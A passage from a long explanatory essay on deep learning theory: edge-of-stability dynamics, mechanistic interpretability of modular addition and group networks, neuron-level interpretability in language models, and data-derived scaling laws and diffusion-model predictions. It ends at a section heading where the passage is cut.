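Adam has its own edge. It gives each weight a different step size, so the relevant quantity is the sharpness after rescaling the weights to match, called the preconditioned sharpness. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) reports that this quantity settled at 38/η for Adam and seven similar methods in full-batch training. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the general threshold as

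(2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where β₁ is Adam's momentum setting, which determines how much of the previous steps carries over into the next. The common value of 0.9 gives 38/η. The ordinary sharpness can keep rising, because Adam can take smaller steps to compensate.

Cohen and Damian's group had already derived a flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. When they removed the swings' push towards lower sharpness, the flow entered sharper regions, took smaller steps there and lowered the loss more slowly. The swings therefore help RMSProp in the long run.

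Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, extend the central flow to momentum, Adam and AdamW, and report that it tracks real training on three kinds of network. They also relate it to their own "rod flow", which treats two consecutive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod. Rod flow averages out only the jump from side to side, while the central flow also averages out the slower cycle in which the swings grow and shrink. In a test with two directions at the edge, as they averaged the rod flow's swings over longer periods, the normalized difference from the central flow's prediction fell from 0.69 for one step to 0.06 for 250 steps.

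*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) derives the central flow as a limit of gradient descent when the loss is a main part plus a very small correction. The derivation is formal rather than rigorous, but it gives a reason to expect the averaging to work.

### Why the sharpness rises

All of these theories assume progressive sharpening, and nobody has a general explanation for it. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that sharpening is stronger with more training data, deeper networks and, under SGD, larger batches. Cohen's group found that it weakens as networks get wider. It disappears in the infinite-width limit of the neural tangent kernel because the curvature hardly changes during training, so this limit cannot explain how real networks reach the edge of stability.

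*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) analyses an exactly solvable model in which the sharpness rises if the starting weights are small and falls if they are large. Uneven noise in the labels can also raise the sharpness, but only through the randomness of minibatches, so this effect cannot explain the rise in the full-batch experiments.

Sharpness also used to be hard to measure in large models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) proposes a substitute, which is 2 divided by the lowest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. Computing it requires only evaluating the loss, so it is practical for large language models. The measure shows both progressive sharpening and the edge of stability.

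### Which standards it meets

Self-stabilization is a good effective theory because it describes the stability of training using only the sharpness and the size of the swings. The central flow is a less typical effective theory because it averages over time but still includes every weight. Researchers know roughly where the central flow fails, though mostly from experiments. It comes close to the first-principles calculations that Simon and colleagues want from a theory, which should closely match measurements.

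The threshold also allows a prediction before training, with very little computation. Anyone who chooses η = 0.01 for full-batch gradient descent can expect the sharpness to level off near 200, if it rises that far. The central flow, however, takes more computation than training the network, because it requires repeated estimates of the sharpest directions and of how their curvature changes. It is feasible only for small networks.

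The theory provides no guarantee about new data. Damian and colleagues' theorem concerns the path of training, and Cohen's group explicitly made no claim that sharpness affects generalization, a link that remains disputed. The theory also provides no mechanism. The central flow uses only the loss and its derivatives, so its equation is the same for a network that classifies images as for one that sorts numbers, and it doesn't show what either has learned.

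## Modular addition: do explanations of single networks add up to a theory?

The central flow predicts where training will take the weights, but not what computation the trained network will perform. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that computation by examining the inside of trained networks. Their most thorough work is on modular addition, which is how we add hours on a clock. A 3-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1 because the count starts again after 12. In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

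In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on this task, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly memorized those pairs, but it took about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds.

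### Adding on a circle

The network places each number on a circle of 113 equal steps. At frequency k, the number n goes n × k steps around, and the network stores the cosine and sine of the resulting angle. Plotted against n, these values are waves. The network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, it computes 100 + 50 as follows:

1. The number 100 goes 1,400 steps, which is 12 full turns and 44 steps, or an angle of 140.2 degrees. Its cosine is −0.768 and its sine is 0.640. The number 50 lands at 70.1 degrees, with a cosine of 0.341 and a sine of 0.940.
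2. The attention and neuron layers combine these values with the trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles. The new cosine is (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864. The new sine is (0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) = −0.504. They belong to an angle of 210.3 degrees.
3. The output layer gives every possible answer a score, the cosine of the difference between its angle and this one. The number 37 is also at 210.3 degrees, so it scores 1, the maximum.
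4. The network adds the scores from all five frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

The total for an answer c is therefore

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where αₖ is the weight of frequency k. One frequency would not be enough. At frequency 14 the number 45 scores 0.998, almost as much as 37, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. But at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets 1.4. The closest wrong answers, 21 and 53, get 2.6.

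### Deleting the waves

Nanda and colleagues fitted this formula to the network's scores, about 1.44 million in all, one for every combination of a, b and c. With only five adjustable weights, the formula explained 95 percent of the variance. Most individual neurons also fit the account. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in a single frequency explained at least 85 percent of the variation in activity, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 percent.

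A good fit does not prove that the network works this way. The philosopher Carl Craver distinguishes "how-possibly" models, which describe parts that could produce a behaviour, from "how-actually" models, which describe the parts that do produce it. Moving from the first to the second requires intervening on the parts. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the rest was mostly noise.

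They also applied these deletions to earlier stages of training. "Restricted loss" is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept, and "excluded loss" is its loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the ordinary test loss barely changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was replacing memorization with the wave algorithm long before its answers to new pairs improved.

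This is a retrodiction, because computing either measure requires knowing which frequencies the network uses at the end of training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the improvement would come.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and found that a small change to the network produces a different algorithm. Transformers with ordinary attention used the method above, which they call the clock. The clock requires multiplying one input by the other, which attention makes easy. When they fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, the network still learned to add, but by another method.

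The second method, the pizza, starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3 = 4, and the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock. The sum 10 + 6 also gives 4, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. All pairs that add up to 4 have midpoints on the line from 2 to 8. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to, which is the same as determining which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in.

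Unlike the clock, the pizza cannot tell sums apart when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a clock face, 5 and 11 have the same midpoint as 1 and 7, although the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 8. In general, the pizza's score is the clock's multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, where p is the modulus, so the signal is weak when the two numbers are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with fixed attention. When they kept one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the network's scores and the clock formula explained 75 percent. Accuracy was 32.8 percent with only the strongest circle and 91.4 percent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

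They then varied the strength of attention gradually and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched at higher attention strengths. Some networks seemed to use both methods at once, on different circles.

The deletion test by Nanda's group could not have distinguished the two methods, because a pizza network also depends on a few frequencies and fails without them. An intervention can therefore show that a part matters without showing what it does.

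Many networks fit neither account. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. Their threshold for a circle was strict, so some of the others may have come close. But some arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and they left those for future study.

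### Shuffling five cards

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) looked for an algorithm that covers more than addition. They trained networks to combine the elements of a group, a mathematical structure in which any two elements have a product. For example, the 120 possible shuffles of five cards form a group, and the product of two shuffles is the result of doing one after the other.

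Mathematicians can represent each element of a group by a matrix, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their product. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use these matrices. In their account, the network turns the inputs a and b into matrices, multiplies them, then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each possible answer c. If c is correct, this gives the identity matrix, whose diagonal has the largest possible sum. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the diagonal sum is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the clock is a special case.

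In one network trained on shuffles, two such representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the scores, and discarding the rest of the scores lowered the loss by 70 percent. Chughtai and colleagues found similar evidence for seven groups and two architectures. But which representations a network used, and how many, varied with the random starting weights. A circuit is a small set of connected parts that carries out one step or task. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that universality holds only in a weak form, meaning that all the networks use circuits from one family, but which ones they use varies from network to network.

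In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment for shuffles of five and six cards but found no matrix multiplication. Instead, almost every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, depending on facts such as where a particular card goes.

One of their neurons checks whether the card in slot 5 ends up in slot 1. Suppose the first shuffle moves that card to slot i, and the second shuffle fills slot 1 with the card from slot j. The first shuffle contributes 2i − 6 to the neuron and the second contributes 6 − 2j. The total is 2(i − j), which is zero exactly when the card ends up in slot 1. The neuron is active only when the total is positive, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is active when the total is negative. If neither is active, the card is in slot 1. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of slots, identify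 the whole shuffle.

Both accounts had strong experimental support, partly because some of the evidence fits either one. Anything that depends only on where one card goes can be written as a combination of a constant and matrix entries from one of the two representations that Chughtai and colleagues found. A network that tracks cards will therefore seem to contain those matrices. Stander and colleagues needed extensive work to find the source of the disagreement, and they warn that confident conclusions are very hard to reach even on a task that mathematicians understand completely.

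### A common algorithm

Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the differences between these networks are superficial. They think all the networks use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to that theorem, a whole number below 15 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. If the remainders are 2 and 4, for example, the number can only be 14.

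Because 113 is prime, it has no factors to divide by, but frequencies can do a similar job. At frequency 14, 29, 37 and 45 are neighbors on the circle, so this frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers spaced 8 apart. Other frequencies narrow it down to different groups, and only the right answer is in every group. If each frequency rules out a fixed share of the remaining candidates, the number of frequencies needed should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues derived a similar prediction for networks with several layers or learned input circles, and confirmed it in experiments.

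The account makes a quantitative claim about networks that nobody had yet analyzed, so it does more than rename earlier findings. But it covers more networks by leaving out detail. The clock and the pizza both use several frequencies to narrow down the answer, yet only the pizza does poorly on numbers on opposite sides of a circle. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires the more detailed account.

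Related tasks give mixed results. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports similar wave algorithms in networks whose weights can take only two or three values, though noise made them harder to interpret. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) finds a different wave pattern for modular multiplication. It cautions that exact analysis may be difficult for other operations because not all of them have a known algorithm.

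### Grading an explanation by its proof

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter test called compact proofs. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less computation, by reasoning about many inputs at once. An explanation is good if it leads to a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the true one. Unlike a compression bound, this guarantee has no chance of failure, because it covers every possible input instead of a random sample.

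Gross's group tried 102 proof strategies on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was the noise that an explanation leaves out. Nanda's group deleted this noise and the network improved, but a proof about the original network has to allow for the worst possible combination of the small errors the noise causes, which build up from layer to layer.

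Chun Hei Yip and colleagues applied the method to the pizza algorithm later that year. The midpoint's angle is only half of what the output needs, so the neurons have to double it. Zhong and colleagues had shown that absolute values can do this approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, but the circuits they saw in trained networks were more complicated. In the account by Yip's group, each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, φ, and is silent for directions more than 90 degrees away. If the midpoint has length r and angle θ, and there are neurons for every direction, their weighted total is

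∫ max(0, r cos(θ − φ)) cos(2φ) dφ = (2/3) r cos(2θ)

which contains the doubled angle. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the area under this curve with rectangles, one per neuron. The error of such an approximation is easy to bound without running the network on every pair of inputs.

Compact proofs also helped with the dispute about shuffles. The earlier explanations had passed deletion tests and fitted most of the variance, but Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) found them too incomplete to yield any useful guarantee on their own. They then found further symmetries in the networks and combined elements of both accounts. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy in about a third of the time needed to check every input, but only for 45 percent of the networks they trained.

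### When several explanations fit

Even unlimited testing may not leave a single explanation. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues examined this with networks that computed logical functions such as "one or the other but not both" and were small enough to list every candidate. Some researchers isolate a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it, while others start with an algorithm and search for the parts that implement it. Both approaches led to many answers. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network.

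These networks are tiny, and the problem may be less severe in larger ones trained on richer tasks. But larger networks contain far more possible circuits, so there is little reason to expect it to disappear. Méloux's group suggests that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for many purposes, but explanations that aren't unique are harder to combine into a theory. If two research groups can find different valid circuits in the same network, a difference between the circuits they find in two networks may reflect only how they searched.

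### Why training produces waves

The best evidence that explanations of single networks add up comes from theorists who took the waves as a fact and tried to derive them. Depen Morwani and colleagues did this in 2023 for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Squaring x + y produces the term 2xy, which supplies the products that the trigonometric identities need. Morwani and colleagues proved that in the network with the largest margin for its size, each neuron uses a single frequency and the neurons together use every frequency. The margin is the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the highest score of any wrong answer. They obtained a similar result for other mathematical groups, with matrix representations in place of waves.

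For addition modulo 113, there are 56 distinct frequencies. McCracken's group notes that earlier researchers found all of them in networks with one hidden layer and no attention, but far fewer in transformers. The theorem therefore explains why waves appear but not why Nanda's transformer used five frequencies. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the study of wave features to sums of up to five numbers.

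In 2025, Daniel Kunin and colleagues derived the order in which a network learns features when its weights start very small. In their theory, the network learns one feature at a time, and the loss drops at each step. For modular addition with squaring neurons, it learns the frequencies in order of their strength in the encoding of the input numbers. One can compute these strengths before training, so the theory comes close to predicting the order in advance.

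The rule can't predict which frequencies Nanda's network learns, however, because that network received each number as a list of 113 entries with a single 1, and all frequencies are equally strong in this code. The frequencies it learns then depend on the random starting weights, which is consistent with the variation that Chughtai and colleagues saw between runs.

The findings on modular addition thus build on each other. Researchers described one network, found where the description failed, and then derived part of the description from the training procedure. They could do this because mathematicians had already worked out the theory of waves and groups, but nobody has a comparable theory of what it takes to continue a paragraph of English.

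### Neurons in language models

Some circuits recur outside mathematics. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses modular addition alongside induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. Chughtai and colleagues cite curve detectors, which appear in the early layers of many image models. But Nanda's group needed a great deal of manual work for a network with 512 neurons and a single task, so doing the same for a language model would take an enormous amount of work.

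The effort required also depends on whether neurons can be understood individually. For years most researchers thought they could not, because many neurons respond to apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents several concepts in each neuron. So researchers trained a second model to separate the concepts in the first, and studied the second model instead.

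In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this was a mistake. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 percent of them have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs. An apparently random mixture is often one concept that has expanded to include related ones. One neuron, for example, first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

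Other tests support parts of this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in a related model for each piece of text, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Written descriptions of neurons could be used to distinguish text that made a neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations word by word, which undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

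In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. One neuron fires for two questions that seem unrelated, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. They also found that individual facts are usually spread over many neurons, though most of these have some recognisable connection to the fact.

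The critics mostly dispute how much this helps. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number of their neurons for each token. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so an explanation of a single prediction gets longer as models grow. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of leading models' inner workings.

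Modular addition gives the critics some support. In Nanda's trained network, most neurons each handled a single frequency. But a list of each neuron's frequency would not show whether the network used the clock or the pizza algorithm, because that depends on how the neurons work together. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that the field also lacks a clear account of what a circuit is. Without one, researchers cannot easily say whether two networks contain the same circuit.

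### The large laboratories change course

Two of the leading teams have meanwhile moved away from seeking complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), whose authors include Nanda and Chughtai, Google DeepMind's team announced a shift from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it can measure progress directly. The team now tests methods on practical tasks with today's models, as Nanda explained in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

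Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks' mechanisms fully, by breaking networks into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now concentrates on work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while methods that translate a model's internal activity into text have advanced faster.

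Much of Lindsey's case rests on urgency, which has no bearing on whether a theory of mechanisms is possible. The difficulty of the work is better evidence on that question, because this team had spent years on it with full access to its own models. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalize, but it now describes them at several levels of abstraction instead of always starting from the smallest parts.

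## Deriving learning curves from the structure of data

No one has a theory of photographs or English text like the one mathematicians have for addition, and some theorists think deep learning will stay unexplained until someone finds one. Recent work has derived a scaling law's exponent partly from statistics of the training text, and has predicted, partly from the training set, individual images that a model generates.

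### No free lunch

The usual argument for a theory of data starts from David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem. As Simon and colleagues summarize it, no single learning strategy can generalize on completely arbitrary data.

Suppose every mango is soft or hard, brown or green, and scented or unscented, which makes eight kinds. A buyer has tasted five kinds and has to guess whether each of the other three is good. If the eight possible combinations of answers are equally likely, every method of guessing gets 1.5 answers right on average, even one that predicts the opposite of any pattern found in the tasted fruit.

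At a real market stall, the eight outcomes are not equally likely, because similar mangoes tend to taste similar. A method that relies on this will beat guessing. So when a network generalizes, its data must have some structure that suits its inductive bias. The theorem doesn't identify that structure, and it doesn't imply that structure alone is enough, since the contrarian method does worse than guessing on the same mangoes.

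Similarity is also too weak a structure to explain much. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that ImageNet's images vary along about 50 dimensions. Splitting each dimension in half gives about 10^15 regions, or nearly a billion for every training image, so almost all of them are empty. Because of this curse of dimensionality, a learner that only compares new inputs with nearby examples would need far more data than anyone has.

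### A small grammar

Cagnetta and Petrini's group studied a stronger kind of structure, in which small parts make up larger ones, as eyes and a mouth make up a face. Their random hierarchy model generates artificial data from random rules of this kind. A tiny version could have these rules:

| Symbol | Can be written as |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | PQ or RP |
| Class 2 | PR or QQ |
| P | ab or ca |
| Q | bb or ac |
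| R | ba or cc |

To generate an example of class 1, we might pick PQ, then write P as "ca" and Q as "bb". We give the network only the string "cabb" and its class.

The pairs "ab" and "ca" are synonyms, because swapping one for the other never changes the class. A learner that knew all the synonyms could replace each pair of letters with one symbol, reducing four letters to two symbols, and then determine the class from those symbols.

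Counting how often each opening pair of letters appears in each class can reveal the synonyms. Strings that start with "ba" or "cc" always belong to class 1, those that start with "bb" or "ac" always belong to class 2, and those that start with "ab" or "ca" are split evenly. Pairs with the same class frequencies are probably synonyms.

In larger grammars the frequencies differ less, and a small training set hides the differences in sampling noise. Take a grammar with eight classes, eight symbols at each level, eight ways to write each symbol, and three levels of rules. It generates 16.8 million strings of eight letters. In a training set of 4,096 strings, a given pair appears in a given position with a given class about eight times. A count of eight has a typical random error of √8, or about 35 percent, which is also the typical size of the real differences. The synonyms therefore begin to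 show at about 4,096 examples. In general, the threshold is

P* ≈ n_c × m^L

where n_c is the number of classes, m is the number of synonyms and L is the number of levels.

Deep networks needed about this many examples to get their test error below a tenth of the error from guessing. At the same point, the output of their inner layers stopped changing when Cagnetta and Petrini's group swapped synonyms, so the networks seem to solve the task by finding the synonyms.

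Two-layer networks could not exploit the hierarchy and needed to train on a large share of all possible strings. The same was true of deep networks in the lazy regime, where features don't change. The group also built hierarchical grammars in which no pair was more common in one class than in another. Deep networks did little better than guess in most of these grammars, even after training on more than 90 percent of the possible strings. So a hierarchy helps only if its parts correlate with the class and the learner can detect those correlations.

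The group also applied the formula to CIFAR-10. With ten classes, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, it gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 images, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This is weak support because nobody measured the levels or synonyms in CIFAR-10 and the range is wide.

### The exponent for text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) applies the same comparison of signal and noise to real text. It uses two statistics of the text to derive how fast the loss falls with more data when the model is large enough for its size not to matter.

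One statistic is how strongly tokens n positions apart are related. For each pair of tokens, the group compared how often they occur n apart with how often they would by chance, then measured the strongest pattern in the resulting table (its largest singular value). This strength falls roughly as n^(−β). This β is unrelated to the one in the Chinchilla formula.

The other is how much a longer context helps. Even a perfect predictor that sees the previous n tokens has some uncertainty about the next one. This uncertainty falls towards a floor as n grows, and the distance to the floor shrinks roughly as n^(−γ).

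The exponent then follows in four steps:

1. In a training text of P tokens, random errors in the table are about 1/√P in size.
2. Relations at distance n stand out from this noise only if n^(−β) is larger than about 1/√P. The model can therefore use a context of up to about P^(1/(2β)) tokens.
3. With a context of n tokens, the loss above the floor is proportional to n^(−γ).
4. Putting the usable context into step 3 gives a loss above the floor proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

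The group tested this on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The measured exponents are 95 percent ranges from GPT-2-style models:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, five smallest datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
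| Measured, all datasets used | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much data should make the usable context 3.7 times longer and cut the loss above the floor by 35 percent.

The predicted and measured exponents match well, though on TinyStories the measured exponent drifts below the prediction as larger datasets are included. Cagnetta and Raventós's group expected such a departure because the usable context eventually reaches the models' maximum context length.

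The theory also covers the loss curve for each context length. If we multiply each loss by n^γ and divide the amount of data by n^(2β), the curves should all line up, and they nearly did. LLaMA-style models trained on TinyStories were an exception. Their curves lined up best with a β of about 0.65, which would imply an exponent of 0.25 for the overall loss, but that loss fell at a rate compatible with 0.185. The group can't yet explain the difference.

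This is close to what a theory of scaling should provide, since nobody adjusted the exponent to fit the learning curve. But it isn't quite an advance prediction, because the group estimated γ by training language models and measuring how their loss fell with context, relying on the model with the most training data. The formula therefore connects two features of the same set of runs. However, the group got similar context curves from several architectures and from infini-gram, which predicts text by counting, so it may be possible to measure γ without training a network.

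The WikiText estimates are also fragile. Correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, so the group used only the first, and its central value for γ comes from three points. In all the experiments, the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens. The formula may not hold for leading models, which train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more.

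Even in this theory, the text alone does not determine the exponent. The full result is

exponent = min(δ, γ/(2β))

where δ describes how quickly the model learns to use the context already within its reach. For a transformer trained on TinyStories, the group found that δ was the larger of the two at every context length it checked, up to 12 tokens, so the text sets the pace. It expects kernel methods and shallow networks to have a small δ, in which case the learner sets the pace. And on some artificial hierarchical data, convolutional networks beat the rate that the formula gives, because they can apply what they learn in one position to every other.

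### Other routes to a power law

Other theorists derive power laws from different assumptions. In 2020, Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan related the exponent to the number of dimensions along which the data vary. In the simplest version, a model's error on a new input is proportional to the distance to the nearest training example. With d dimensions and P training examples, this distance shrinks as P^(−1/d). An exponent of 0.185 would then require only five or six dimensions. With 50 dimensions, ten times as much data would reduce the error by less than 5 percent. Smoother tasks give larger exponents, but Cagnetta and Petrini's group thinks the smoothness needed for real images is unrealistic.

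Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models learn discrete skills, or "quanta", starting with the most common. Suppose the k-th most common skill appears with frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a), and a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn any skill. With P examples it learns about P^(1/(1+a)) skills, and the ones it still lacks add a loss proportional to P^(−a/(1+a)). A loss exponent of 0.185 then requires a to be about 0.23. On this view, the loss on a task that needs one particular skill should fall suddenly, and the total loss looks smooth only because it averages over many skills.

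We can test this account against the one based on context by cutting a training text into pieces of ten tokens and shuffling them. If the power law comes from using longer and longer contexts, it should break down once the model can use all ten tokens. If it comes from learning rare skills, the loss should keep falling as a power law, because many of those skills fit within ten tokens.

A power law might also come from the network. Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 that the superposition of features in a network can produce one even if the features follow no power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power-law scaling in networks trained on random walks on graphs. In a simple random walk, the next step depends only on the current position, so a longer context doesn't improve prediction and the context-based derivation cannot apply. These explanations may all be right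 in different settings, so an observed power law does little to support any one of them. Correctly predicting the exponent for two datasets is better but still limited evidence.

### Predicting individual images

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attempted a more specific prediction. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. To learn this, a network receives training images with added noise and estimates the originals. The estimate with the lowest average error is a weighted average of the training images:

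estimate = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / (2σ²))

Here y is the noisy image, the xᵢ are the training images, and σ is the noise level. The closer y is to a training image, the more weight that image gets and the more strongly it pulls y towards itself. The process ends in an exact copy of a training image, so a network that learned its task perfectly could not produce anything new.

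Kamb and Ganguli derived the best estimate a convolutional network can make under two restrictions. Its estimate for a pixel can depend only on a patch of surrounding pixels (locality), and it must apply the same rule everywhere in the image (translation symmetry). The resulting estimate has the same form as the unrestricted one, but it compares patches instead of whole images, and a patch can come from any position in any training image. Distant parts of the new image can then follow different training images, producing a mosaic.

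Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The perfect denoiser can reproduce only these two. With patches of three by three pixels, the restricted denoiser can produce any black-and-white image in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. For example, it can produce stripes two pixels wide but not one pixel wide.

They then gave the formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. The formula included a correction for image borders, where the usual padding with zeros tells the network its position. The table gives the median r², the share of the variation in pixel values that the prediction accounts for, for two types of convolutional network:

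| Training images | ResNet | UNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the image becomes a leg or not without information about how many legs the image already has.

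This is an unusually demanding test, because a theory that predicts only averages could not pass it. Kamb and Ganguli did have to measure from the trained networks how the patch size shrinks during generation. The UNet's figure for faces also comes from a different version of the theory, which drops translation symmetry and fitted better. Faces in CelebA are always in about the same place, and a UNet's receptive field covers enough of the image for it to use this.

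The theory is less accurate for networks with attention, which can connect distant parts of an image. On CIFAR-10 the median r² fell to 0.77, still above the perfect denoiser's 0.48. These networks often produced a recognisable object where the formula gave a jumble of patches. The experiments used small images, and most larger image generators rely on attention, so the theory leaves out much of what makes their images coherent.

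### Where locality comes from

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the architecture, but in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the images. They found that the best linear denoiser also relies mostly on nearby pixels, even though nothing in its design favours them, because neighbouring pixels in ordinary photographs are correlated. On specialized datasets, the denoiser's pattern of reliance was very different. They used these findings to build a formula that matched a trained network's estimates better than earlier formulas did.

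In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) tested the role of the architecture by training variants of a UNet on the same 1,000 faces and generating images from the same starting noise. The standard network, with three pooling layers, produced fairly realistic new faces. A network with four pooling layers, which let each output pixel depend on a larger area of the input, mostly copied training images, and one with two produced distorted images. Reducing the number of channels blurred the faces, even though it didn't change the size of the area each pixel depended on.

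The data were identical in every case, so their statistics cannot explain the differences. Locality cannot explain all of them either, because the blurred faces came from a network with the standard patch size. These results are compatible with the finding by Lukoianov and colleagues that photographs favour local rules, but they show that a network has to be able to use such rules without also being able to memorize whole images.

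*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* mentions earlier findings that diffusion models with different designs tend to produce similar images when trained on the same data. Levine and Weiss used a small training set and deliberately included poor designs. Among designs that work well, the data may still determine most of what the images look like.

### Does the theory have to start with data?

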